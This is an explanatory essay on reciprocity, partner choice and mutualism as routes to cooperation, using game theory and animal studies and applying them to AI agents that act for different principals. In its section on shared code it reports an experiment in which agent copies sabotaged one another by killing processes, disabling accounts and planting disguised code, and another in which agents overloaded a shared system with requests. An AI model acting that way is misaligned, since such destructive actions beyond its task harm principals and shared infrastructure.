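# How much weight reciprocity can bear as a route to cooperation among AI agents

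## Three explanations of cooperation between unrelated individuals

In direct reciprocity, an individual makes a sacrifice to help another on condition that the other has helped it. This is the best-known explanation in biology of why animals that are not close relatives help each other, and psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have used it to explain human cooperation too. The two main rival explanations are partner choice, in which individuals compare what possible partners offer and take, keep or leave them accordingly, and mutualism, in which helping benefits the helper even if the recipient does nothing in return. These explanations also bear on software agents acting for different people and firms, which have begun to trade with one another and draw on the same resources. It is an open question what, if anything, will make these agents cooperate reliably.

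### Why helping a stranger is a puzzle

Natural selection should produce behaviour that helps the actor survive and reproduce. Yet animals give one another care, food, information and support, as Schweinfurth and Call (2019) note in *Reciprocity*. In each case the helper gives something up and another animal benefits. If the tendency to help is heritable, individuals that accept help but give none should leave more offspring than helpers do, and helpers should become rarer.

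The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of this problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each starts with 1 point. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 2, the other gets 2 | You get 0, the other gets 3 |
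| **You defect** | You get 3, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; if they defect, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Either way, defecting gets you 1 more, which is the amount you would have given up by helping. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2. A social dilemma is any situation like this, in which each party does better by not helping but all do better if everyone helps. The units can be offspring, money or hours of work.

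The model makes the simplifying assumptions that players meet only once, cannot choose whom they meet, and gain nothing from helping. Direct reciprocity drops the first assumption, partner choice the second, and mutualism the third.

Biologists have a well-established explanation for cooperation between relatives, called kin selection. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping can spread if the helper's relatedness to the recipient, r, exceeds the cost of the help divided by its benefit (r > c/b). When this condition holds, the helper passes on fewer copies of the gene, but its relatives pass on enough extra copies to outweigh the loss. *Evolution of Cooperation* illustrates the rule with worker ants, which are sterile but pass on shared genes by helping the queen. With the payoffs in the table, c/b is one half, so helping a full sibling, whose relatedness is also one half,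 would only break even. Kin selection explains much of the help that animals give, but not help between non-relatives.

### Direct reciprocity

Two neighbours water each other's plants. Ann gives up a few evenings in June to water Ben's while he is away, and Ben does the same for her in August. Each gives up 1 unit of benefit and gains 2, so both are better off than if neither had helped. If Ben forgets or doesn't bother, Ann's plants die, and he should expect her not to water his the following summer.

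The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that this pattern could sustain help between non-relatives even when the helper gives something up. Ten years later, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Hamilton modeled the idea as a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two players may play repeatedly. A player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds, but this deters defection only if another meeting is likely enough, given what the helper gives up and the recipient gains. Ann keeps the same partner and changes how she treats him in response to what he did, which biologists call partner control.

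Ann and Ben's exchange is reciprocity because it is contingent, meaning that each one's help depends on the other's earlier help. A record of favours cannot establish contingency, because two gardeners who would water anybody's plants would leave the same record as Ann and Ben until one of them stopped. An experiment therefore has to vary the earlier help and see whether the later help changes. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe one that Krams and colleagues carried out in 2008 with flycatchers, small birds that will attack an owl near a nest. Each pair of flycatchers could help a pair that had helped them before or a pair that had not. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked the owl near their earlier helpers, two stayed at their own nest, and none went to the pair that had not helped. Because the birds could have helped either pair, a general readiness to attack owls does not explain the result.

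Biologists also use the word "reciprocity" for two other rules. *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats* distinguishes direct from indirect reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, A helps B because B has helped A. In indirect reciprocity, A helps B because B has helped C and so has a reputation for helping, as when you lend your ladder to a neighbour known for lending things. In generalised reciprocity, which is looser than either, A helps whoever comes next because somebody has helped A, as a driver let into a queue by one stranger may let in another.

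These rules require different kinds of knowledge. *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* explains that generalised reciprocity needs no recognition of individuals, only a memory of having received help, while indirect reciprocity needs information about dealings between third parties. Direct reciprocity lies between them, since A must recognise B and remember what B did. Rules that require less knowledge give less protection against those who never help. A driver who never lets anyone in still benefits from the good mood of those who do, because generalised reciprocity does not direct help to those who earned it. Some biologists would require more and reserve the word "reciprocity" for animals that calculate costs and benefits, but Schweinfurth and Call reject this restriction.

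### Partner choice

Somebody who gets a bad haircut usually goes to another hairdresser next time rather than retaliating. A hairdresser with competitors nearby therefore has a reason to take care even with a new customer, and neither side needs to keep track of favours.

Noë and Hammerstein (1994) made this the basis of a theory in *Biological Markets*. They observed that the central problem in models derived from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is how to stop one given partner from cheating. In a market, the chooser takes the best of several offers, so supply and demand determine how much each side gives. They explained the step from two players to three with an invented pair of species. A "boa constructor" guards a nest in the desert, and a "shadowbird" may lay its own eggs there and shade the whole clutch with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed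 bird, and six with a long-tailed one. Growing a tail reduces the number of young the bird can raise from six to five if the tail is short, and to three if it is long.

If only one bird applies, the snake will accept a short tail, because any bird is better than none. The bird grows one and raises five young, where a long tail would have left it with three. If two birds apply for the one place, they must grow their tails before the snake decides. If both grow short tails, each has an even chance of the nest and can expect 2 young (half of six, minus one for the tail). A bird that grows a long tail against a short-tailed rival is sure of the place and gets 3, while the rival gets −1 because it has grown a tail without getting the nest. If both grow long tails, each can expect 0. A long tail is better whatever the other bird does, so both grow one.

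So the birds are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, and the snake benefits from their failure to cooperate. It would lose this advantage if the birds could agree to keep their tails short, and it could lose it if comparing birds were difficult. Noë and Hammerstein show that when many individuals are making offers and comparing them is easy, choosiness leads to better offers. When comparison is difficult, good offers can persist, but so can a second outcome in which choosers accept whatever they are offered and the offers are poor.

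Their model deliberately leaves out cheating because, they argue, many offers cannot be withdrawn, such as a tail that has already grown. They acknowledge that where offers can be withdrawn, the freedom to change partners helps cheats as well as victims. It lets a victim leave a cheat, but it also lets the cheat leave before the victim has had time to respond.

### Mutualism

Two households share a long lane, and each needs to get a car out after it snows. Suppose that digging costs a household 1 and gives the other household 2, as in the table, but that the household that digs also gains 1.5 from the stretch it clears. If the neighbours dig, a household gets 3.5 by digging and 3 by staying in. If the neighbours stay in, it gets 1.5 by digging and 1 by staying in. Each household does better by digging whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. If the digger's own gain were only 0.8,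 the dilemma would remain, because that gain is less than the cost of digging.

Many biologists use "mutualism" only for partnerships between species. A wider sense that also covers members of the same species is more useful for comparing explanations, because the comparison concerns where the helper's reward comes from. Sometimes the reward comes from another's selfish behaviour, an arrangement biologists call pseudo-reciprocity. For example, a café owner puts out free newspapers because customers who stay to read order a second coffee, though they are not repaying a favour. Noë and Hammerstein mention plants that grow small "food bodies" which ants eat. The ants defend the food in their own interest, and so protect the plant from herbivores.

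Pseudo-reciprocity can look much like reciprocity, since benefits flow in both directions. *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay*, a study of how chimpanzees groom one another, reports the view of some researchers that most animal cooperation is of this kind: both parties benefit immediately, and neither takes a loss that a later favour must make up for. Ben's reason for helping Ann is also unclear. He may water her plants because she watered his, because she could easily ask the neighbour on the other side next year, or because he likes sitting in her garden. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they predict different things about what happens when Ann stops helping, the other neighbour moves away, or Ben buys a garden of his own.

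### AI agents and the people they act for

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. *Agentic Misalignment*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes such systems as making decisions and acting for users through tools like email clients and coding environments. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If two agents of the same principal get in each other's way, the principal can change their instructions. Agents of different principals have no common superior who can do this, and their interests may differ, so the biologists' question arises for them in much the same form.

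Markets are the most obvious place for AI agents to meet. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts for companies (*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't*, 2026). It also reported that Mastercard had launched a service a month earlier through which agents complete transactions with each other (*Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026).

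In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees during one week in December 2025. Each agent worked from a short interview with its principal and a budget of $100, and closed deals without human approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. This shows that agents can find each other, haggle and agree on behalf of different people. It is weaker evidence about whether agents cooperate when they could gain by cheating, because the principals were colleagues, Anthropic had promised that the exchanges would take place, and the company says it did not make the market especially competitive. A sale at a price that suits both sides is also close to mutualism. It becomes a dilemma when one side can take the money and send nothing, or send something worse than it described.

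Agents also meet in shared code. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test prompted by something the company had seen in real use. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language, and none was told about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's processes, disabled accounts and planted code disguised as a rival's. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs reached a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The situation is harsher than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because only one language can win and a truce may require an agent to give up the task its principal set.

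A shared budget matches the table more closely. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. An agent that asks more often improves its own chances, but when all the agents do this, they overload the system. The agents set up programs that asked 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

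### Three tests

Anyone who hopes to rely on reciprocity, partner choice or mutualism in such settings can put the same three questions to each.

*Can cooperation start?* In a population of defectors, everyone gets 1. A lone cooperator who joins them gets 0, and so has good reason to stop cooperating before anyone has had the chance to reciprocate. Explaining why established cooperators continue doesn't explain how they started. For AI agents, the starting point is partly a design choice, because a developer can build in a willingness to cooperate first, though the firm that deploys the agent must still find that willingness worthwhile.

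Players who always cooperate get 2 each with one another, but a single defector among them gets 3, so unconditional cooperation invites exploitation. Newcomers are a separate problem because they have no history to judge them by. If established parties treat strangers well, a cheat can keep coming back as a stranger, but treating strangers badly prevents honest newcomers from ever getting established.

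Some of what these explanations require is easier for deployed agents than for animals, and some is harder. A rat must remember who fed it, whereas an agent can keep a complete log of every dealing if its developer gives it somewhere to store one. But Anthropic points out that an operator can copy an agent or turn it to a new purpose at will, and that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A flycatcher, by contrast, cannot take on a new identity. Agents also spend someone else's money. Reciprocity requires a party to withhold help from those who withheld it, and partner choice requires it to be free to leave, but a principal may permit neither. For example, a firm that needs parts by Friday will not want its purchasing agent to refuse to deal with the only supplier who has them because that supplier was unhelpful in the past.

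## How direct reciprocity works and what it requires

The prospect of losing Ann's help deters Ben from defecting only if they are likely enough to meet again. To find out how likely, suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma above repeatedly, with the same payoffs in every round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

### The value of another round

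Suppose Ann cooperates until Ben defects and then defects for good. If Ben always cooperates, he gets 2 in every round. If he defects in the first round, he gets 3, but then only 1 in each later round, because Ann has stopped helping and he does best to stop too. So by defecting he gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round.

The players must not know which round is the last. If they knew it was the fifth, both would defect in that round because they would have no future cooperation to protect. Nothing they did in the fourth round could then change the fifth, so they would defect in the fourth too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. The usual remedy is to toss a weighted coin after each round to decide whether there is another. The chance of another round is called the continuation probability, δ. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method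 with the same payoff table to test language models.

The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to an average of 1/(1−δ) rounds. With δ = 0.8, the average is five rounds, although one game in five ends after the first. Ben can expect 2/(1−δ) in total if he cooperates, and 3 + δ/(1−δ) if he defects from the start. Cooperating is at least as good when

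2/(1−δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, Ben expects 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. At δ = 0.25, he expects about 2.7 from cooperating and 3.3 from defecting, so he defects.

The threshold of one half is the cost of helping divided by its benefit, c/b. A favour that takes little from the giver and helps the recipient a lot therefore needs only a small chance of another meeting. If a favour costs 1 and is worth 10 to the recipient, a 10% chance of another round is enough. If it is worth only 1.1, the chance must be above 90%. Hamilton's rule for relatives has the same form, with relatedness in place of δ.

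### Tit-for-tat

Ann can deter Ben from defecting without threatening to defect forever. She can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying his previous move. If Ben defects once and then cooperates, he gets 3 and then 0, instead of 2 and 2. He gains 1 for certain and loses 2 with probability δ, so the threshold for δ is again one half.

*The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes the two computer tournaments that made tit-for-tat famous. In the first, 14 submitted programs played one another in games of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and had the highest average score. The second tournament drew 62 entries from people who could study the first result, and tit-for-tat won again.

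Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent. It defects only after its partner has defected, so at best it can tie. It did well overall because it reached mutual cooperation with many different programs, while more aggressive programs did badly against one another. In the first tournament, the eight highest-ranking programs never defected first.

The results also depended on which programs entered. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone submitted it to the second tournament, and it came 24th.

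### Mistakes and forgiveness

The programs in these tournaments never made a move by accident, but Ben might, for example by falling ill in the week he had promised to water Ann's plants. The table shows five rounds of play, with Ann's points first.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both play tit-for-tat** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |
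| **Ann plays tit-for-tat, Ben always defects** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 7 |
| **Both play tit-for-tat, Ben slips in round 2** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 8, 8 |

After Ben's slip, Ann retaliates in round 3, while Ben helps her because he is copying her earlier cooperation. In round 4 he retaliates for her retaliation, and they keep alternating. Both now average 1.5 points per round instead of 2. Such a feud always leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would, because the standard definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma, as given in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, requires two rounds of mutual cooperation to be worth more to a player than one round of exploiting and one of being exploited.

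A second mistake may end the feud or turn it into mutual defection. In a very long game between two tit-for-tat players who are equally prone to slips, each of the four outcomes in the payoff table occurs a quarter of the time. Their average payoff is then 1.5, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer only delays this result. Mistakes do much less damage in short games. With δ = 0.8 and one slip per hundred moves, about nine games in ten end without any mistake. Tit-for-tat is therefore most fragile in the long relationships where reciprocity has most to offer.

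The obvious repair is to forgive some defections. If Ann retaliates only after two in a row, a single slip doesn't start a cycle of retaliation. But if Ben notices her rule, he can defect every other round and average 2.5 per round. Ann can avoid this by playing generous tit-for-tat, in which she forgives at random, cooperating after any defection with some probability g.

Ann can forgive only some of Ben's defections before he has reason to stop cooperating. Each time Ben defects, he saves 1. If there is a next round, which has probability δ, he loses Ann's help, worth 2, unless she forgives him, which she does with probability g. Cooperation remains worthwhile for him as long as 2δ(1−g) is at least 1, so g can be at most 1 − 1/(2δ). With δ = 0.8, Ann can forgive up to 37.5% of defections. If both players forgive a third, a slip in a long game leads to two retaliations on average before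 one of them forgives. At δ = 1/2, Ann cannot forgive any defections, because even certain retaliation is only just enough to keep Ben cooperating.

### Possible, but not inevitable

Game theorists have generalised these calculations in results known as folk theorems because they were common knowledge in the field before anyone published them. The theorems concern equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, players who repeat a game can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the game played once. Hammerstein points out in *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* that this requires the expected number of future meetings to be large enough.

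Mutual defection gives each player 1 per round. Any arrangement that gives both players more than this on average can survive if the future is long enough and each threatens to defect permanently as soon as the other breaks it.

That covers many arrangements, some of them unfair. Suppose Ann helps in every round while Ben skips every third one. She averages 1.33 and he averages 2.33. With δ = 0.9, neither gains by breaking the arrangement, because Ann would rather have 1.33 than the 1 she would get if neither helped. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however high δ is, because if Ben will never help, Ann loses 1 each time she helps him and gets nothing back.

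The theorem therefore shows that self-interested players can sustain cooperation, but not that they will arrive at it. Even if they do, cooperation may not last, as *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve et al., 2025) explains. In a population of tit-for-tat players, nobody defects, so nobody needs to retaliate. Players who have lost the ability to retaliate do just as well as the others and can become common by chance. Defectors can then exploit them and take over.

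Cooperation can return in a similar way. Among permanent defectors, a player who would return a favour but never offers one first does no worse than anyone else. If such players become common by chance, someone who cooperates first can profit from their responses. In simulations by Graser and colleagues, populations of 100 moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Average cooperation never exceeded 78.5% across all the benefits and continuation probabilities they tried.

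### When a partner can leave

Everything so far assumes that Ann and Ben are stuck with each other until chance separates them. Hammerstein thinks this assumption severely limits what repeated games can explain about animals. He contrasts neighbours, who would have to move house to get away from each other, with motorists, who can drive to another petrol station.

Suppose Ben can move easily. He lets Ann water his plants in June, leaves before it is his turn, and finds another helpful neighbour. He gets 3 in each round, minus the switching cost, s, of leaving one partner and finding the next. He would get 2 in each round if he stayed and cooperated, so he does better by leaving when s is less than 1.

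This condition does not include the continuation probability. Even if Ann is certain to live next door for the next twenty years, that doesn't deter Ben if he will be gone by August. Tit-for-tat doesn't protect her either, because her retaliation would fall on whoever moves in after him.

Ben needs new partners who are willing to help a stranger. If a share p of them cooperate and the rest defect, he averages 1 + 2p − s. When moving is free (s = 0) and more than half of his new partners cooperate, this is more than the 2 he could get by staying with a cooperator. This kind of exploitation therefore works best where cooperation is already common.

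In 1993 the biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar applied this argument to animals that move around. According to Hammerstein, they emphasised that switching partners can be profitable and concluded that mobility seriously restricts the evolution of cooperation in many species. Graser and colleagues show more generally that when players can leave freely and know nothing about a new partner's past, no equilibrium exists in which everyone cooperates from the first meeting. Tit-for-tat always begins by cooperating, so it is no longer an equilibrium, however high δ is. But the freedom to leave also lets victims abandon defectors, and in Graser and colleagues' simulations it increased cooperation overall.

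### How caution makes leaving costly

Enquist and Leimar suggested that gossip and suspicion of strangers could each partly offset the effect of mobility. Suspicion helps because it delays cooperation in every new relationship. If Ben's next neighbour won't water his plants until he has lived there for a while, Ben loses something by leaving Ann, even if the move itself takes no money or effort.

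In the simplest version, everyone defects for a fixed number of rounds at the start of each new partnership, then cooperates for as long as the partner does. Anyone who defects after this opening loses the partner. The table compares an honest player, who follows this rule, with a runner, who waits through the opening, defects on the first round of cooperation, and leaves. It assumes that δ is 0.8, moving is free, and everyone else is honest.

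| Cautious opening rounds | Honest player's average per round | Runner's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.52 |

One cautious round lowers a player's payoff from starting with a new partner by 1, since both players get 1 where established partners would get 2. The runner still does slightly better than honest players, though the earlier calculation implies they should be exactly level, because honest players also lose partners by chance and must then play a cautious round with someone new. With two cautious rounds, running no longer gives an advantage.

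In a working paper of the same title, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) show that, in general, T cautious opening rounds are enough if the ratio of benefit to cost is at least (1−δ^(T+1))/(δ−δ^(T+1)). When the ratio is 2, as it is for Ann and Ben, one round is never enough, and two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, compared with one half when neither could leave.

Caution also lowers honest players' average from 2 to 1.64, even though nobody is cheating. Economists call the opening series of defections a "trust-building phase". Graser and colleagues remark that players build trust by staying, because a partner who has waited this long probably expects to cooperate.

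Another form of caution is to refuse to deal with strangers. *Suspiciousness and the option not to interact facilitates trustful cooperation* (Priklopil, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2017) models players who sometimes know whether the person they meet is a cooperator or a defector. When they don't know, trustful players go ahead and suspicious ones decline. Suppose that declining gives the same payoff as mutual defection. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, trustful cooperators then take over from any starting mix, even one almost entirely of defectors, if players know the type of more than half of those they meet. Below that level, the population cycles and no strategy wins permanently. Defectors exploit trustful cooperators, suspicious cooperators displace the defectors, and trustful cooperators return once defectors are rare.

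Traders can also reduce what a cheat stands to gain. Hammerstein's example is a large heroin deal in which either side might run off with what the other has brought. If the seller hands over one portion at a time and the buyer pays for each before getting the next, a cheat can escape with only one portion. If Ann and Ben divide each favour into ten instalments, the gain from cheating falls from 1 to 0.1, so a switching cost of just over 0.1 makes leaving unprofitable. This works only for divisible favours, and ten small exchanges may take more effort than one large one.

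### The requirements

Direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation between self-interested parties when the following conditions hold:

- Repeated meetings: the chance of another round must be at least c/b, and the parties must not know which round will be the last.
- Recognition: Ann must be able to tell Ben from everyone else. If he can come back under another name, he can escape her retaliation without finding a new victim.
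- Memory: tit-for-tat requires Ann to remember only Ben's last move, but she must keep it in mind until they next meet, and do the same for every other partner she has.
- Patience: the calculations above treat a point next year as worth as much as a point now. If Ben values it at only 60% as much, a 0.8 chance of another round counts for 0.48, and he will defect.
- Readable actions: Ann must be able to see whether Ben helped. A defection she overlooks has the same effect as one she forgives, so with δ = 0.8, cheating pays if she misses more than 37.5% of them. If she mistakes help for defection, she starts a feud.
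- Costly exit: leaving a partner and finding another must cost at least as much as a cheat gains from one act of exploitation. The cost may come from the move itself or from the caution of strangers.

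## The evidence that direct reciprocity is rare in animals

Many social animals seem to meet these conditions. Monkeys, for example, spend years among companions they recognise and deal with every day. Hammerstein observed in 2003 that anyone starting from the models would expect reciprocity to be widespread among such animals. Yet he could find only a modest number of examples from three decades of research, and evidence was scarce even among monkeys and apes.

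He gave his reasons in eight theses, which together with later work suggest three kinds of explanation. Animals may be able to leave a partner so easily that retaliation doesn't matter. They may lack the patience, memory or judgement that reciprocity requires. Or their cooperation may come from something else, such as kinship or mutualism, that produces the same pattern of favours given and received. The first two would make reciprocity rare, while the third may only make it hard to prove.

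### Partners who can leave

In his first thesis, Hammerstein objects to models that hold two players together as if by "magic glue". In his second, he argues that repeated meetings do not prove that animals are playing a repeated game. A motorist may fill up at the same petrol station every Friday because it is cheap, while remaining free to drive on. A biologist who calculates δ from two animals' repeated meetings assumes that neither will take what it can get and leave, which is what most needs explaining.

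The black hamlet is a coral-reef fish that produces both eggs and sperm. Each fish usually has more sperm than it needs to fertilise one partner's eggs, so eggs are scarce, and a fish would gain by fertilising those of several partners. Hamlets ready to spawn gather in the afternoon and pair off. One releases a parcel of eggs for the other to fertilise, then they swap roles and keep alternating until they finish. Eric Fischer described this behaviour in 1980 and interpreted it as tit-for-tat.

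Hammerstein objects that two hamlets that had to stay together would not need tit-for-tat. Both must get their eggs fertilised before nightfall, and both gain by fertilising the other's, so neither would have any reason to hold back. Hamlets are tempted to cheat because there are other fish nearby, so one could fertilise all its partner's eggs and then take its own elsewhere. Handing over the eggs a few at a time prevents this, just as instalments do in the heroin deal.

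James Friedman and Hammerstein used Fischer's data in 1991 to model whether a hamlet would gain by leaving its partner. How much a fish loses by switching depends on how long it takes to find a new partner, how soon spawning ends for the day, and how many eggs the new partner will trade. They concluded that with egg parcels like those Fischer observed, a hamlet has no incentive to cheat, because its present partner still has enough eggs left to be the best one available.

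Hammerstein's third thesis is that biologists have neglected partner switching and the markets in which it happens. Switching is easy to neglect because biologists seldom see it in many species. But animals may stay together because they would do no better by leaving, and a biologist who ignores the alternative partners will then miss the reason for the cooperation.

Impala, a kind of antelope, also exchange favours in small portions. They comb ticks out of their coats with their teeth but cannot reach their own heads and necks, so two impala take turns, and each gives about as much grooming as it gets. Unrelated impala groom each other too, and lambs begin grooming adults other than their mothers within weeks of birth. An impala in a herd has plenty of other partners within reach, but the biologist Richard Connor suggested that having to groom first in each new exchange is enough to discourage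 cheating. Cautious opening rounds put the same kind of burden on a runner.

These two cases suggest that free movement restricts reciprocity but does not rule it out. Animals can divide eggs and grooming into portions so small that a cheater gains little, but they cannot divide help in a fight this way.

### Impatience

Impala and hamlets also repay each other quickly. Hammerstein's fifth thesis is that nearly all the convincing animal cases involve quick repayment, and his sixth is that standard models cannot explain why. In those models, reciprocity works equally well whether a partner returns a favour in a minute or a year, as long as the partner is likely enough to return it.

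Direct reciprocity may be rare in animals because it is hard to learn. An animal that has to learn that helping others benefits it is unlikely to connect a favour with a reward that arrives much later, just as someone with a stomach ache blames the fish they have just eaten rather than the steak they ate last week.

Experiments with blue jays support this idea. In 1995, Kevin Clements and David Stephens had captive jays play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for food. *The economic basis of cooperation* (Stevens and Stephens, 2004) reports that the birds did not cooperate in this game but readily did in a second one that offered no reward for cheating. The jays could evidently learn to cooperate in an artificial game when cooperating benefited them immediately.

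Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tested whether impatience was the obstacle to reciprocity, using 16 jays in eight pairs. One bird in each pair chose freely between two perches, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The experimenters controlled the other bird's moves by lighting only one of its perches. The free bird received 4 food pellets if both cooperated, 2 if both defected, 6 if it alone defected and 0 if it alone cooperated, which is twice Ann and Ben's payoffs.

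The controlled bird either always defected or played tit-for-tat. The food either came after every round or collected in a transparent box that opened after every fourth round. Each free bird experienced all four combinations. The experimenters first used payoffs that made cooperation the better choice. Once the birds were cooperating, the experimenters switched to the Prisoner's Dilemma for 1,000 free choices.

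| | Food after every round | Food held for four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner always defects** | Cooperation fell towards zero | Cooperation fell towards zero |
| **Partner plays tit-for-tat** | Cooperation fell in five birds and held in three | Cooperation stayed high |

If a tit-for-tat partner has just cooperated, a jay gets 6 pellets at once by defecting and 4 by cooperating. Over the next four rounds, however, constant defection brings 12 pellets and constant cooperation brings 16. A jay that eats after every round gets the 6 pellets before it sees the later loss, but the box makes it wait until it can see the whole pile, so it can compare the totals.

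Hammerstein cites this experiment to show that timing matters, but he omits that waiting for food preserved cooperation only when the partner also reciprocated. The jays therefore responded to reciprocity, though they did not practise it strictly themselves, since they still cooperated about half the time after their partner had exploited them.

Jays did much worse when both birds were free to choose. Stevens and Stephens tested four pairs this way, rewarding the birds after every round. In the last third of 1,700 trials, both birds cooperated in only 5% of trials, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. They both cooperated 54% of the time in another game, where each bird could feed only its partner and so gave up nothing by being generous. Bautista and Martín found no cooperation among coal tits, even in a weak version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. These are small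 experiments on two species of bird, and Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangements they needed to stabilise cooperation were special.

How impatient would an animal have to be for reciprocity to fail? Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, use a standard formula for the value of a delayed reward:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the value falls. A reward loses half its value when the delay reaches 1/k. With Stevens and Hauser's estimates of k, this takes 1.5 seconds for a pigeon, about 6 seconds for a rat, and about six years for a person.

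Tit-for-tat deters Ben from defecting only if the next round is worth at least half as much to him as it would be if it were played now. A pigeon in his place would have to play that round within 1.5 seconds, even if it were certain to happen, because a delayed reward loses half its value to a pigeon in that time.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference between species, because the animals were waiting for food and the people for money. Stevens and Hauser point out that impatience also depends on the setting. Blue jays strongly prefer immediate food in the laboratory, but in autumn they hide acorns to eat later. An animal that cannot wait for food in an experiment may still be able to maintain a long relationship with a companion.

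### Counting, memory and judgement

Stevens and Hauser predict that reciprocity will be rare in animals partly because it also requires counting and memory. Animals can distinguish numbers exactly only up to about four. A rat trained to press a key 4 times for food usually gets the number right, but if the target is 24, it often presses anywhere from 20 to 30 times. An animal with such a rough sense of number could miss a partner's habit of returning slightly less than it received. Each new partner also adds to what an animal has to remember.

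Reciprocity may not require exact accounts, however. Hammerstein cites a review by the anthropologist Joan Silk, who concluded that strict bookkeeping seems to harm human friendships. A heavier load on memory also does not always reduce cooperation. In 1998, Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind had people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and some of them also played the game Memory between rounds. Those who played Memory used a form of generous tit-for-tat instead of a strategy that demanded more memory, but the overall outcomes were the same.

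Judging a partner's behaviour may be harder than remembering it. An animal whose partner fails to help has to work out whether the partner refused or was unable to. Hammerstein's eighth thesis is that such demands severely restrict the evolution of reciprocity. He argues that tit-for-tat seems to require very little thought only because the models leave this problem out.

Yet limited reasoning can also protect cooperation. Hammerstein's seventh thesis is that the way a species makes decisions shapes the cooperation it can evolve. His example is a human experiment that Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986. Their subjects played a fixed number of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner, then repeated the game many times with other partners. Since everyone knew which round was the last, perfect reasoners would have defected from the start.

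The subjects learned to defect near the end, but defection never spread back close to the first round. Selten and Stoecker attributed this to trial-and-error learning. Players tended to defect a little earlier in the next game if their partner had defected first, and later if they had defected first themselves. In simulations, these adjustments made defection start only slightly earlier, so most of the cooperation survived.

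### Other explanations for the same behaviour

When an animal stops helping a partner that has stopped helping it, Hammerstein's fourth thesis holds that this response need not have evolved to deal with cheats. A hamlet fish that receives no eggs from its partner may leave for the same reason that animals give up on any task that isn't working.

The partner loses the exchange either way, and Hammerstein accepts that this gives it a reason to reciprocate. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as reciprocity. The main reply to the claim that reciprocity is rare is also about definition. Carter (2014) argues in *The Reciprocity Controversy* that reciprocity seems rare outside humans mainly because the meaning of the word has changed over time.

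Changing the definition of reciprocity makes no difference where nobody has shown that an animal's help depends on having been helped. A monkey that supports a former groomer in a fight may do so because it would benefit from defeating the same opponent, or because the two are related, rather than in return for the grooming. Animals can also force help from one another. An animal that gives up food to stop another from pestering it benefits at once and needs no later favour. Stevens and Hauser attribute most animal cooperation to kinship or immediate benefits.

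Even the convincing cases have rival explanations. *Altruism among non-relatives* (Connor, 1995) lists impala grooming among the behaviours that models other than the Prisoner's Dilemma may explain. Hammerstein objects to the best-known case, blood-sharing among vampire bats, because the original study did not test whether a bat that refused to share was less likely to get help later.

#### Grooming and support among macaques

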